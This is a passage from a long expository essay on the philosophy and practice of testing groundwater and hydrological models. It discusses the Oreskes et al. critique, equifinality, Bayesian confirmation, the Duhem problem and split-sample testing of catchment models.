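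In this case, the heads did rule out one structure, and a mistake in one parameter could not make up for a missing process. But the heads did not settle every parameter in the most detailed model, which split the shale into three beds with two minor aquifers between them. When the modelers multiplied the transmissivity of one of these aquifers, the Niobrara chalk, and the conductivity of the Pierre Shale by the same factor, the computed heads hardly changed. As in the strip aquifer, different pairs of values fit the heads about equally well. The expected error for the Pierre Shale was 95 percent, compared with 24 percent for the lowest of the three shales.

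A 44-hour pumping test at the town of Wall did not settle which model structure was right. The team that ran the test analysed the data with a standard formula that ignores the shale. Bredehoeft and colleagues showed that a formula with leakage and storage in the shale also fitted the data, but gave less than half the standard formula's value for the sandstone's conductivity. Their formula gave only the product of the shale's conductivity and specific storage, so they had to take the storage from their regional model to get the conductivity.

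Direct tests on laboratory samples and in boreholes gave the shale a conductivity ten to a thousand times lower than the regional models needed. The three hydrologists inferred that most of the leakage passed through fractures that the small tests had missed. That is plausible, but it is also a new auxiliary hypothesis, which reconciled the model with the tests. They then sought a different kind of evidence by using the flows to simulate how sulfate would spread through the aquifers, and the result agreed reasonably well with the sulfate in the wells. This is better support than another hundred head measurements would have been, since heads alone do little to constrain how much water moves.

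The Dakota case therefore only partly supports Konikow and Bredehoeft. It shows that calibration can leave a parameter or even a process undecided, but also that data can rule out a model that hydrologists might otherwise have kept. The assumption ruled out here was common. Konikow and Neuzil (2007) list five regional groundwater models, covering areas from the coastal plain of Virginia to the northern Midwest, that could not compute the water released from storage in confining layers. If those layers did release much water, calibration presumably assigned it to another source. Modelers can also make the opposite mistake. According to *Model Post Audit for the Sundre Aquifer, North Dakota*, one model attributed 98 to 99 percent of the pumped water to leakage from the aquifer above, but a later study put the share at 33 percent.

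### Equifinality and limits of acceptability

Keith Beven, a hydrologist at Lancaster University, thinks modelers should expect different models to fit the same data equally well, and plan for it. In *A manifesto for the equifinality thesis*, Beven (2005) argues that many different models of an environmental system are usually acceptable and hard to reject. He calls this equifinality, a term geomorphologists use when similar landforms arise from different processes and histories.

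His evidence comes largely from running models many times with random parameter values. One of his examples is MAGIC, a model of soil acidification and water quality, in which the researchers varied 12 parameters. In studies like this, good fits appear in many parts of the parameter range, not only near the best one. The best fit can also move a long way when the modeler changes the calibration data or the measure of fit.

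Beven gives several reasons why different models can fit the same data. Hydrological models have many parameters compared with the information in the data, and a modeler who adds a process to test an idea about it usually adds parameters without collecting more data. Even a mathematically perfect model would have competitors that fit as well, because its inputs and the observations used to judge it contain errors. These errors are hard to separate because the modeler sees only one mismatch between prediction and observation at any one place and time. The predicted and observed values may also be different quantities, since a grid block and a field sample differ so much in size.

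The usual response is to search for the best parameter set and ignore the others. In 1992 Beven and Andrew Binley proposed a method that keeps every set that does well enough. In its later form, it works like this:

1. Estimate the errors in the data and use them to set limits of acceptability, the range within which a model's output must fall.
2. Draw many parameter sets at random from plausible ranges and run the model with each.
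3. Reject every set whose output falls outside the limits.
4. Make the forecast with all the survivors and report the spread.

*On hypothesis testing in hydrology* (2018) argues that modelers must set the limits before they run any simulation, and that the limits might depend on the model's purpose. If modelers set the limits after seeing the results, they can widen them until a favourite model passes.

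Suppose the head at the ridge of the strip aquifer is 13.7 metres, give or take half a metre, and the modeler tries recharges from 10 to 200 millimetres a year with a wide range of transmissivities. The models that fit this head all have nearly the same ratio R/T, and all predict a head between 9.9 and 10.7 metres halfway to the river. But their travel times from there to the river range from 43 to 870 years, so a proof that pollution needs at least 500 years to arrive would hold in only some of them. If the modeler then measures the outflow and gets model A's value, give or take 20 percent, only models with recharges between 80 and 120 millimetres a year still fit, and the travel times narrow to between 72 and 108 years.

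Statisticians have criticised Beven's method because the modeler chooses the measure of fit, so the resulting weights need not be true probabilities. He replies that conventional methods treat the model's structure as correct and its errors as measurement errors, although the real errors are often much larger. Bayesian statisticians have their own way of weighing rival models. Officials have to choose, however, and may not welcome a wide spread of forecasts.

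A more serious limit is that the surviving models can only come from those that someone thought to try. If they all leave out the same process, they can agree with one another and still be wrong. Yeh and colleagues warn that when they treated uneven ground as uniform or neatly layered, calibration gave a unique answer, but one that could be physically incorrect and could change with the pumping scenario. Hunt and colleagues calculated uncertainty by a different method. Only three of the six forecasts fell within the calculated range when their model treated the ground as a single zone, but all six did when they used a much more detailed model.

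Wrong model structures seem fairly common. *The conceptualization model problem* defines a "surprise" as new data that overturn the accepted conceptual model, and estimates from limited evidence that surprises occur in 20 to 30 percent of model analyses. More random sampling would not have prevented them. Beven wrote in 2012 that limits of acceptability call for critical experiments that can distinguish between rival models.

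In 1993, Carrera and colleagues proposed a way to choose among rival models. According to *On the (im)possible validation of hydrogeological models*, they thought it "absurdly utopic" to expect an accurate description of the ground and expected modelers to end up with several equally likely alternatives. They recommended examining the mismatches between each model and the data, checking that the model's parameter values are reasonable, and computing theoretical measures of its validity. They also favoured models with few parameters, because these give more robust estimates.

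None of this helps a modeler choose between model A and model B if heads are the only data. Their mismatches are identical, they have the same number of parameters, and a conductivity of 20 metres a day is as reasonable for sand as one of 2. The modeler could choose between them only by knowing enough about the climate to rule out one of the recharge values. A modeler who prefers fewer parameters could instead replace R and T with the single parameter R/T. That model fits the heads just as well and does not predict the outflow, since the heads contain no information about it.

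### Ties that more data can break

Oreskes and colleagues call two models "empirically equivalent" if they produce the same results. They say that scientists can choose between such models only on grounds other than evidence, such as simplicity, elegance, or personal or political preference.

This does not follow for models A and B, which give the same heads but different results for the river. Philosophers usually call theories empirically equivalent only if they make the same predictions about everything anyone could observe. For example, one person may hold that the universe as a whole is at rest in absolute space, and another that it is drifting at a constant speed. If Newton's laws are true, no measurement of moving bodies could show which of them is right.

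The philosopher Larry Laudan had objected to this sort of inference before the *Science* paper appeared. In *Demystifying Underdetermination*, Laudan (1990) accepts that for any finite body of evidence, indefinitely many incompatible theories entail it, but he considers this almost trivial. It shows that evidence cannot prove a theory, but not that all the theories that fit are equally reasonable. If they were, he says, it would be as reasonable to believe that the Earth is flat as that it is a slightly flattened sphere.

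Absurd models can also fit the strip aquifer data. A model with a recharge of 5,000 millimetres a year and a transmissivity of 50,000 square metres a day reproduces the heads exactly, as model A does, but it is far less credible because only 500 millimetres of rain fall there a year.

Laudan also discusses a claim between these extremes, that every theory has at least one rival with equally good support. He thinks it may be true but that nobody has shown it. A defender of the 1994 paper could reply that Laudan was mainly arguing against relativists who held that scientific method cannot decide between theories at all, whereas Oreskes and colleagues mostly want to show that nobody can prove a model true. The claim Laudan calls almost trivial is enough to show that, but it does not support their further statement that only taste or politics can decide between models that fit the data.

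In most of the earth science examples, more data could distinguish between models that fit equally well. A river gauge can distinguish model A from model B, and the record of falling heads counted against a Dakota model without storage in the shale. Oreskes and colleagues give another example in a note. Related fossil animals in Africa and South America once seemed to fit continental drift and land bridges between the continents equally well. Geologists later settled the question in favour of drift, largely with evidence from the sea floor.

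But even when more data could distinguish between models that fit equally well, someone may have to decide without those data. They may cost too much to collect or, as with a waste repository, take thousands of years. The premise is therefore sound as a claim about the data people have at a given moment, and Oreskes and colleagues write that the "available" data always underdetermine a model's results.

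How much the choice between models A and B matters depends on the decision. A farmer who wants to know how deep to drill halfway between the ridge and the river can use either model, because both give the same answer there. A town that draws its drinking water from the river needs to choose between them, and should pay for the gauge.

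## What agreement and disagreement with data show

Suppose the town pays for the gauge and finds that the river gains 32 litres a second along each kilometre, as model A predicts. The match is good evidence for model A, but Oreskes and colleagues deny that any such match can prove a model true. They return to the woman who said that she would stay home and work on her paper if it rained. Her friend finds her at home working on the paper and concludes that it is raining. But the weather may be fine, and she may have stayed in because the paper mattered more to her than going out.

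The friend has reasoned as follows:

If p, then q. q is true. Therefore p is true.

Inferring that p is true because p implies q and q is true is a fallacy called affirming the consequent, since q can be true for some other reason. For an aquifer, p is the model with all its inputs and q is a hydraulic head that a hydrologist calculates from it. If q is false, however, it is valid to infer that p is false. The three authors conclude that a failed prediction shows that something in the model is wrong, but a correct prediction never shows that the model is right.

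They add that however many observations agree with a model, "any conclusion drawn from them" still commits the fallacy. That is too strong, because the friend's only mistake is treating the rain as certain. Suppose it rains on nine days of a 30-day month, and the woman stays home on all nine and on seven of the 21 dry days. A friend who called every day would find her at home 16 times, nine of them on rainy days. So finding her at home raises the chance of rain from 30 percent to 56 percent. If she stayed home on only one dry day, finding her there would raise the chance to 90 percent. A correct prediction is stronger evidence for a model when it would probably have failed had the model been wrong.

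### Confirmation by degrees

Oreskes and colleagues accept most of this in the same part of their paper. They use "confirmation" for the support a theory gains when observations match its predictions, and they write that such observations make a model more probable but don't demonstrate that it is true. They give the example of Ptolemy's astronomy, which observations confirmed extremely well for centuries before the Copernican revolution overturned it.

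Oreskes and colleagues also care about how varied the observations are. The Sandia contractors had argued that testing a repository model under conditions irrelevant to the regulations wastes resources and can lead people to reject an adequate model. Oreskes and colleagues grant that this sometimes happens. But they think that success in very different circumstances gives important support to a model's account of the underlying processes, and that failures help to show where the model stops being adequate.

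Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, makes it possible to calculate how much variety is worth:

P(model | data) = P(data | model) × P(model) / P(data)

P(model) is the prior, the probability that someone assigns to the model before seeing the data. P(data | model) is the likelihood, the probability of getting these data if the model is true. P(model | data) is the posterior, the probability of the model given the data. P(data) is the sum of prior times likelihood over all the models under consideration, and dividing by it makes the posteriors add to one.

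Suppose a hydrologist compares models A and B, the two aquifers with identical heads, with a model C that has A's recharge but a slightly lower transmissivity, so it predicts higher heads. She gives A, B and C prior probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. She then measures a head close to the one A and B predict. Allowing for measurement error, she puts the likelihood of such a reading at 0.8 under A, 0.8 under B and 0.1 under C. Later she measures the flow into the river, and it fits the recharge in A and C.

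| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Likelihood of the measured head | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Prior × likelihood | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| Posterior after the head | 0.485 | 0.485 | 0.03 |
| Likelihood of the measured flow | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.8 |
| Posterior after the flow | 0.93 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

The head measurement counts heavily against C and leaves A and B equally probable. More head measurements would not separate A from B, because each one multiplies their probabilities by the same number. A thousand more wells could bring C's probability close to zero, but A's would never rise above one half. One measurement of a different kind raises A's probability to 93 percent.

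The calculation also shows why a model can be good enough for a decision before anyone knows whether it is true. Pollution from halfway along the strip takes 87 years to reach the river under both A and C, because the travel time depends on the recharge and not on the transmissivity. After the flow measurement, the hydrologist can give that answer a probability of almost 99 percent, although she still isn't sure which model is right.

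The priors are a matter of judgment. A colleague who began by thinking A three times as probable as B would still think so after any number of heads.

A more serious problem is that the true model may not be on the list. Suppose the aquifer has a fault that A, B and C all ignore, and the measured head has a likelihood of only 0.08 under A and B and 0.01 under C. All three models fit badly, yet the posteriors are again 0.485, 0.485 and 0.03, because they depend only on the ratios between the likelihoods. A careful modeler would notice the low likelihoods and look for a fourth model, but she would have no such warning if the missing model predicted the same heads as A. She can set aside some probability for "none of these", but to update it she would have to know how likely the data are if every model she has thought of is wrong, and nobody can calculate that.

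### Assigning blame for a failed prediction

A mismatch seems more decisive than a match, and official bodies have repeated the idea. The National Research Council's *Models in Environmental Regulatory Decision Making* (2007) contains the statement that complex computational models can never be truly validated, only "invalidated". But the prediction followed from the model together with its auxiliary hypotheses:

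If p and a₁ and a₂ and … all hold, then q. q is false. Therefore at least one of p, a₁, a₂, … is false.

This is the Duhem problem. Recall the hydrologist who predicted that the head in a well would fall by 2 metres and saw it fall by 5. Suppose she had been 90 percent sure of her model of the aquifer and only 60 percent sure that nobody would drill nearby, and that she regards the two questions as unrelated. The chance that both assumptions held was 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, and the failure rules that case out. Three cases remain:

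- The model is right and someone has drilled: 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36
- The model is wrong and nobody has drilled: 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06
- The model is wrong and someone has drilled: 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04

If a fall of 5 metres is equally likely in each of the remaining cases, the probability that her model is right drops only from 90 to 78 percent (0.36 out of 0.46), while the probability that nobody has drilled drops from 60 to 13 percent. The fall counts mostly against the assumption she trusted less. That is reasonable, but it also lets someone who is sure enough of a model explain away many failures.

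She should go and look for the new well. If she finds it, measures how much the farmer pumps, and reruns the model with that figure, and the model then predicts a fall of 5 metres, that counts as a new success. If she only adds an imaginary well sized to make the numbers agree, she learns nothing. Oreskes and colleagues mention a related proposal by the hydrologist C. F. Tsang that modelers should always evaluate a model step by step, because a fault is easier to find when only one thing at a time can be wrong.

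Ayer, Quine, Lakatos and Kuhn all questioned whether anyone can prove a hypothesis false, but the paper still sides with Popper that this is possible in principle, whereas proving one true is not. Even then, an observation can refute only the model and its assumptions together, and only if the observation itself is correct. The paper insists elsewhere that data are full of inferences, so in practice refuting and confirming differ less than the logic suggests. Its description of practice fits this smaller difference better, since typically some data agree with a model's predictions and some do not, and few models are entirely confirmed or entirely refuted. It also says that its authors had never seen a paper state that "the empirical data invalidate this model".

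### Errors in the program and errors in the model

With a computer model, the fault may also lie in the program or in the approximations that let a computer solve the equations. The philosopher Eric Winsberg, whose argument Jebeile and Ardourel examine, thinks that scientists often cannot separate these errors from errors in the underlying model. When a model is complex and non-linear, he says, they can rarely give a strong mathematical argument that the computed results are close to the exact solution. Instead, they show that the equations and numerical methods together give results reliable enough for the purpose. In his words, "simulation results are sanctioned all at once". The results could then match the data well even though a numerical error was hiding an error in the physics.

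Another philosopher, Johannes Lenhard, argues that modelers cannot finish checking the program before they turn to the data, because a model cannot run until its adjustable parameters have values, and modelers want to choose good values from the start. Jebeile and Ardourel answer that modelers do go back and forth between the program and the data, but can repeat the two checks separately once they have settled on the values. That seems logically right to me, though it depends on modelers actually repeating the checks.

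Margaret Morrison objects that Winsberg exaggerates. She argues that past numerical mistakes do not show that numerical methods are unsound, and that engineers have well-developed techniques for particular kinds of error, which they apply in a deliberate order. She concedes that the error from dividing space and time into steps is hard to estimate, and that verification and validation are not completely independent.

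Jebeile and Ardourel side with Morrison for some fields and with Winsberg for others. Their main evidence is the spread of formal verification. They cite a 2017 survey of 283 people who work with simulations, in which 35.8 percent said they checked models by systematic trial and error and 21.2 percent by formal methods, the second most common answer. Modelers in defense, healthcare and business were more likely to use formal methods, while those in science and engineering leaned towards trial and error. Winsberg conceded in 2018 that separating verification from validation more or less works in some engineering contexts, and that engineers regard the separation as essential for simulations of nuclear weapons safety.

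They infer too much from the storm surge model ADCIRC when they conclude that complexity sets no limit to these methods. The proofs they describe concern the mesh, the rules by which its triangles become wet or dry, and a way of running only part of the program. None of them bounds the difference between the computed water levels and the exact solution of the non-linear equations, which was Winsberg's concern.

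His worry applies less to a simple groundwater model. The equation for the heads in the strip aquifer is linear, so the Lax theorem holds for it, and a modeler can also halve the block size and the time step to see whether the heads change. If they hardly change and still differ from the heads measured in the wells, she should suspect the conductivities or the conceptual model before the arithmetic.

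Pronskikh, in *Computer Modeling and Simulation*, offers two rules for cases where the sources of error are harder to separate. Scientists should avoid altering a model that has passed its code checks while comparing it with data, so that those checks keep their value. They should also simulate the same system with two or more different models. This makes a programming error easier to spot, since two teams are unlikely to make the same one, but it gives little protection against a mistake about the ground that both teams share. Sornette, Davis and colleagues (2007), in *A General Strategy for Physics-Based Model Validation*, quote a Sandia report that calls the use of code comparisons for validation "improper and dangerous". They take the milder view that comparing codes can help someone choose between them but cannot establish that either is valid.

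### Does the argument prove too much?

Everything so far applies to theories in general. Newton's laws also need auxiliary hypotheses, and their successful predictions confirm them without verifying them. If the argument shows that nobody can verify a groundwater model, it also shows that nobody can verify the best theories in physics, so it is hard to see why it should make anyone distrust groundwater models in particular.

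John Sterman, who builds computer models of businesses and economies at MIT, made this objection in a letter to *Science* in 1994. Sornette and colleagues quote him as writing that "Any theory is underdetermined and thus unverifiable", whether it is a large computer model or "the simplest equations". The journal published his letter under the title "The Meaning of Models", along with contributions from the three authors and the ecologist Edward Rykiel. In *Testing ecological models* (1996), Rykiel held that a model's operation and data can be validated but its theory cannot.

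The *Science* paper had already conceded this, adding that it becomes more obvious "the more complex the hypothesis". If a model rests on 50 independent assumptions, each with a 99 percent chance of being true, the chance that all are true is 61 percent. With 200 such assumptions, it is 13 percent. This arithmetic supports the paper's point, but it again concerns the model's truth, not its reliability.

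A better reason to treat these models differently is that less evidence supports them. People have tested Newton's laws on pendulums, cannonballs and planets, and Darcy's law in many columns of sand, but a model of one valley can be tested only in that valley, usually with a few kinds of data. In her later chapter, Oreskes argues that successful prediction in science has mostly been limited to short, repetitive processes with a small number of measurable variables, and that even there scientists usually succeeded only after learning from earlier failures. Weather forecasters can learn this way because they find out the next day whether it rained, but people forecasting where radioactive material will be in 10,000 years can't wait to see whether they were right.

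So Sterman is right that the logic applies to more than numerical models. The case for special caution about them has to rest on the evidence for each model and how similar models have performed, and it will be weaker for some models than others.

Sterman did not conclude that modelers can validate their work after all. In *All models are wrong* (2002), he rejects validation in the sense of establishing truth and cites the *Science* paper among works that recognize its impossibility. He wants modelers to run many kinds of test, and complains that they focus too much on reproducing historical data. One of his examples is DICE, the model of climate and the economy by the economist William Nordhaus. In its early version, the excess carbon dioxide in the atmosphere in year t was

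M(t) = β E(t) + (1 − δ) M(t − 1)

where E is the year's emissions and δ is the share of the excess that leaves the atmosphere each year, set at 1/120. Nordhaus estimated β from annual data by regression, a standard way of fitting an equation, and got 0.64. Taken literally, 36 of every 100 tonnes emitted never enter the atmosphere, and the model has nowhere else to put them. The carbon that leaves later also vanishes for good, although real oceans and forests fill up and return some of it. Sterman points out that the model violates the conservation of matter, and that correcting this increases the warming from a given amount of emissions.

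No further fitting to the same record would have revealed the mistake. Sterman found it by asking where the carbon went. This is a reason to reject a model that does not come from a mismatch with the data, and it is hardly a personal or political preference. (Nordhaus's later model, RICE, does conserve carbon, though Sterman still considers it too optimistic.)

### Trust as a running product

Sornette and colleagues, a group of physicists, earth scientists and mathematicians, find the impossibility claim "hardly news", because statisticians have taught for decades that a test can reject a hypothesis or fail to reject it, but never prove it. They also think sweeping claims of impossibility have little practical value when people only want approximate answers. For example, physicists worked out the laws of heat and fluid flow by ignoring most of what individual molecules do.

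In place of a verdict, Sornette, Davis and colleagues, in *Algorithm for Model Validation*, propose a running score. A new model starts with a trust of V = 1, and each test multiplies it by a factor F:

V after the test = F × V before the test

F depends on three quantities. The grade p measures how well the model's output matches the observation, and q is a reference value for how well other conceivable models would do. The third, c, rates how important and how new the test is compared with earlier ones. In their examples they use

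F = [tanh(p/q + 1/c) / tanh(1 + 1/c)]⁴

The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so once a model fits well, a better fit adds little trust. If p equals q, F is 1 and the trust stays the same. The power of four was chosen so that the best possible result on a completely new test roughly triples the trust. A bad result on such a test can reduce it almost to nothing.

They apply the formula to the very simple Olami-Feder-Christensen model of earthquakes, in which stress builds up on a grid and discharges in avalanches. Where they have no formal statistical test, they rate the fit p/q as 0.1 (poor), 1 (marginal) or 10 (good), and they rate c as 1, 10 or 100.

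| Feature of real earthquakes | c | p/q | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small ones outnumber large ones in a regular way | 10 | perfect | 2.4 |
| Foreshocks and aftershocks cluster around large ones | 100 | 10 | 2.9 |
| Their rates change over time in a known way | 1 | 0.1 | 0.47 |
| Larger earthquakes have more aftershocks | 10 | 10 | 2.4 |
| Foreshocks do not clearly increase with the size of the main shock | 1 | 1 | 1 |
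| Most aftershocks start on the main rupture or at its edge | 10 | 10 | 2.4 |
| Earthquakes cluster along faults | 100 | 0.1 | 0.0004 |

After the first six rows, the trust score is 18.8, which Sornette and colleagues take as support for the model as a description of earthquake statistics. But the model contains no geological faults, and the last row lowers the score to 0.0075. They conclude that the model is unusable as a realistic predictor of earthquakes, though it can illustrate some of their statistical properties and suggest new questions.

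The scheme makes people state which tests they consider important, and it gives little credit for repeating an easy one. The authors acknowledge that the numbers are largely expert judgment. If they had rated the fault test at c = 10, the final score would have been 0.07, and at c = 1 it would have been about 9, though they call that rating unrealistic. They also acknowledge that a test's relevance is hard to judge when its conditions do not overlap with those of the decision. This is the main difficulty for a waste repository, and having an expert choose a value of c does not help resolve it.

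The formula also does not account for the Duhem problem, because it counts every failure against the model. In the same paper, quantum mechanics scores about 1,400 after seven tests. One failure as bad as the fault test would lower that score to 0.6, below the starting value, but physicists who got such a result would first suspect the apparatus.

The examples support Oreskes and colleagues more than their critics acknowledge. Of the four models that Sornette and colleagues take from their own research, three scored about 7 or more before later tests lowered their scores to 0.012 or less. One was a model of how sunlight travels through broken cloud. Its score had reached 7.0, which Sornette and colleagues say people would have read as close to a convincing validation. New measurements of the light's path then reduced the score to 0.003.

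Sornette and colleagues also discuss a model of stock market returns. Its inventors already knew that large price swings tend to follow one another over long periods, and they designed the model with this in mind, so Sornette and colleagues do not count the pattern as a test. By the same standard, a groundwater model's match to the hydraulic heads used to calibrate it would give no reason to trust the model.

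## Testing a model on data held back from calibration

Because a good fit to the calibration data is weak evidence, hydrologists often keep some of the data for a later test. Suppose a hydrologist has 20 years of heads from the strip aquifer. She adjusts the parameters until her model reproduces the first ten years. Then, without changing them, she runs the model through the next ten years with the recorded rainfall and pumping, and compares the computed heads with the measured ones. Groundwater textbooks called the first step "calibration" and the second "verification".

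Oreskes and colleagues reject the label "verification" because no match can show that a model of an open system is true. They also object that the model typically fits the held-back data poorly, and modelers then adjust the parameters again. They cite *Introduction to Groundwater Modeling* for the admission that calibrated models need "additional refinements" at this stage. In their view, needing these refinements means that the so-called verification has failed and that the second step is "merely a part of the calibration".

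A small calculation shows what the retuning costs. Suppose half of all calibrated models are robust, meaning that they would go on predicting well in similar years, while the other half fit the first ten years only because someone tuned them too closely. Robust models pass the second step nine times in ten, and the others three times in ten. Then

P(robust | pass) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75

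A pass raises the probability that the model is robust from 50 to 75 percent. But if modelers retune every failing model until it fits, every model passes, and passing no longer distinguishes robust models from the rest. The retuned models may well be better, since they draw on 20 years of data instead of ten, but no data remain to test whether they are.

The complaint therefore applies to modelers who retune and report only the final match. A modeler who reports the first comparison, before adjusting the parameters, has run a real test. If her model fails that test, the probability that it is robust drops to 12.5 percent, using the same numbers.

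### Forced empirical adequacy

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued in *The Scientific Image* (1980) that science need only aim at empirically adequate theories, not true ones. A theory is empirically adequate if everything it implies about observable things is correct. Someone can accept atomic theory as a reliable guide to what instruments will show without taking a view on whether atoms exist.

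Oreskes and colleagues suggest that one could call a calibrated model empirically adequate, but that its adequacy is "forced" because modelers have to adjust it again whenever more data arrive. They contrast telling people that a model is "verified" with telling them that it has "forced empirical adequacy", a description that would reassure few people who live near a proposed waste site.

They use van Fraassen's term "empirical adequacy" rather loosely, though. His standard covers everything observable, including future events and events that nobody measures. A calibrated model has matched only the measurements taken so far, so "forced fit" would have been more accurate. Model B matches every head in the strip aquifer but gets the flow into the river wrong, so it was never empirically adequate, even before the town installed its gauge.

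### The exchange of 1992

Ghislain de Marsily, P. Combes and P. Goblet made the best-known defence of testing on unseen data in their 1992 comment on Konikow and Bredehoeft. *On the (im)possible validation of hydrogeological models* quotes it at length. The three argued that Popper's views on refuting theories had little relevance to groundwater models, which rest on mass balance and Darcy's law. Mass balance is "a principle, not a theory", and nobody seriously expects an experiment to overturn it. Darcy's law is an empirical observation that hydrologists have applied in a huge number of cases. It fails in a few very special cases, where the error usually matters little.

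They said the remaining uncertainty is in the geometry of the aquifer and the values of the parameters, which is why they wanted the tests. A modeler who compares the model's predictions with data not used in calibration either finds something to improve or gains support for her choices. Oreskes and colleagues quote the three as being satisfied with "engineering confidence" and as trying only "to do our level best".

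According to *On the (im)possible validation of hydrogeological models*, Konikow and Bredehoeft answered that calling models "valid" misleads the public and makes hydrogeologists "look foolish to our scientific colleagues". But they agreed that post-audits, which compare old predictions with what later happened, are useful.

The two sides therefore agreed on most of the substance. A post-audit also tests a model on unseen data, and it is a stricter test because the data did not exist when the modeler made the prediction, so she could not have tuned the model to them. Anyone who thinks post-audits are informative should accept that a fair test on withheld data shows something. The two sides still disagreed about the word "validated", and Konikow and Bredehoeft had the better case on that point, because most people do not take it to mean "our level best".

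De Marsily and his colleagues were right that nobody needs to retest Darcy's law at every site. But a model can obey both laws and still fail, as the Dakota model that omitted storage in the shale did. The observed heads revealed that mistake, which supports their claim that data can test a model's structure, provided the data include conditions in which the mistake affects the model's results.

### Klemeš's four tests

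Hydrologists who study rivers had already worked on how demanding such conditions should be. Their models usually compute streamflow from rainfall and evaporation over a catchment, the area of land that drains to one point on a river. Klemeš (1986), in *Operational testing of hydrological simulation models*, proposed that the harder the task, the harder the test should be. He arranged the tests in four levels, which differ in whether the modeler changes the period, the place or the conditions:

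| | Similar conditions | Contrasting conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Same catchment | Split-sample test | Differential split-sample test |
| Neighbouring catchment | Proxy-basin test | Proxy-basin differential test |

The split-sample test is the easiest, and the textbooks called its two steps calibration and verification. Refsgaard (2007), in *Hydrological Modelling and River Basin Management*, describes one on six catchments in the Narmada basin in India. His team typically calibrated on three years of streamflow and tested on three others, and the results were slightly poorer in the test years. This test suits a modeler who wants to fill a gap in the record of a river whose catchment has not changed.

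To model a river without a gauge, she needs evidence that her method works where she cannot calibrate. In a proxy-basin test, she transfers the parameters from one catchment to a neighbouring one and compares the result with the neighbouring river's record, which she has kept out of the calibration. Refsgaard and his colleague Knudsen ran a similar test in Zimbabwe. They first simulated two catchments blind, choosing the parameters from field data and their experience with another catchment.

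The differential split-sample test uses a single catchment but calibrates and tests the model under different conditions. A modeler who wants to use the model for a different climate calibrates it on dry years and tests it on wet ones, or the reverse. Human activity can also change the conditions. In the early 1980s Refsgaard helped to build a model of groundwater and streams around the river Suså in Denmark, where a waterworks had begun pumping in 1964. The team could have calibrated the model on the years before pumping began and tested it on the years after. Instead they used all the head data for calibration, and Refsgaard later wrote that they had missed a "unique opportunity".

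The fourth test changes both place and conditions. A modeler might calibrate the model on wet years in one catchment and test it on dry years in another. This is the relevant test for forecasting how a warmer climate will affect an ungauged river.

Klemeš wrote that the scheme contained "no new and original ideas", that the power of its tests was rather modest, and that passing all of them was necessary for a model to be adequate but not sufficient. In private he was more pessimistic. Years later he told the hydrologist Vazken Andréassian, who recounts it in *On the (im)possible validation of hydrogeological models*, that he had expected modelers to use any excuse to avoid the tests, because those with a product to market "know only too well that they would not pass it".

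Klemeš was at least partly right. Refsgaard writes that few people had used the scheme by the time he and Knudsen applied it ten years later. The article had more than 750 citations by the end of 2021, but many modelers still choose easier tests. *A Gated Catchment Hydrology Model (GCHM) for Physically-Interpretable Rainfall-Evapotranspiration-Runoff Simulation* (2026) ranks the years by total streamflow and divides them so that the calibration and test data cover a similar range of wet and dry years. This is a sensible way to estimate how well a model will do in familiar conditions, but it removes the contrast between calibration and test conditions that Klemeš wanted.

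### What the harder tests found

Refsgaard and Knudsen (1996), in *Operational validation and intercomparison of different types of hydrological models*, compared three models on the Zimbabwean catchments. NAM treats a whole catchment as a few connected stores of water. MIKE SHE divides it into a grid and uses maps of soil, vegetation and terrain. WATBAL's level of detail is between the two. A different experienced team ran each model. All three performed equally well when calibrated on at least one year of data, but without calibration, MIKE SHE and WATBAL did marginally better than NAM. MIKE SHE's detailed physics thus gave it little advantage in predicting streamflow, even when the test years were much wetter or drier than the calibration years.

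Three catchments are too few to show how often models fail. Coron, Andréassian and colleagues (2012), in *Crash testing hydrological models in contrasted climate conditions*, used 216 in south-east Australia, where rainfall varies greatly from decade to decade. They calibrated three simple models on every ten-year window in each catchment's record, which usually ran from 1974 to 2006, and tested each calibrated model on every window that did not overlap the one used for calibration. Most catchments allowed 156 such tests.

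Some decades are harder to simulate than others, so they did not compare the raw errors. They measured

added error = ε(D→R) / ε(R→R) − 1

Here ε(D→R) is the error in decade R when the modeler has calibrated on decade D, and ε(R→R) is the error when she has calibrated on R itself, which is about the best the model can do there. A value of 0.2 means that calibrating on the other decade made the error 20 percent larger. The typical (median) results were roughly these:

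| Model | Calibrated parameters | Added error, similar rainfall | Added error, calibration decade 15% wetter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR4J | 4 | 18% | 30% |
| MORDOR6 | 6 | 18% | 40% |
| SIMHYD | 7 | 20% | 30% |

A modeler who tested only on decades with similar rainfall would have expected an added error of 18 to 20 percent, which was too low for a drier decade. The models lost less accuracy when they were calibrated on a dry decade and tested on a wet one. They systematically predicted too much water for a dry decade after calibration on a wet one, and too little for a wet decade after calibration on a dry one. When rainfall differed between the decades by 10 to 20 percent and potential evaporation by 1 to 2 percent, the predicted total volume was typically off by about 20 percent.

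Coron and colleagues suspect that errors in the water budget are a main cause, and the quantities involved make this plausible. A catchment with the median values in their study receives 860 millimetres of rain a year, of which 120 run off. If the other 740 evaporate, a 5 percent error in modelled evaporation amounts to 37 millimetres, almost a third of the streamflow. Calibration can hide this error in one decade by adjusting other parameters, but the adjustment may not suit the next. Consistent with this explanation, the largest failures occurred in catchments where little of the rain runs off.

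Individual catchments differed widely from the average, however. On the Rose River, GR4J did about equally well whichever decade it was calibrated on. On Pranjip Creek, its errors grew steadily with the difference in rainfall between the calibration and test periods. Coron and colleagues could not identify which catchment features explain this, so a modeler has to test her own catchment rather than rely on a good result from a similar one.

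Holding data back can also make the calibrated model worse. Shen, Tolson and Mai (2022), in *Time to Update the Split-Sample Approach in Hydrological Model Calibration*, calibrated two simple models in 463 catchments and compared many ways of dividing the record. The most robust choice was to calibrate on all the available data and skip validation. They could find this out only by keeping a further period for testing, so even this result relied on held-back data. Holding some data back still gives a modeler a better idea of how good the model is. She can get both benefits by running the test first and then recalibrating on the full record, although the test score then belongs to a slightly different model from the final one.

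### Streamflow models that learn from data

Neural networks now compete with models built from physical processes. The usual type in hydrology is the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which processes weather data day by day and stores information from earlier days. It has far more adjustable parameters than GR4J, so its fit to the training data is very weak evidence that it predicts well, and researchers depend on held-back data to judge it.

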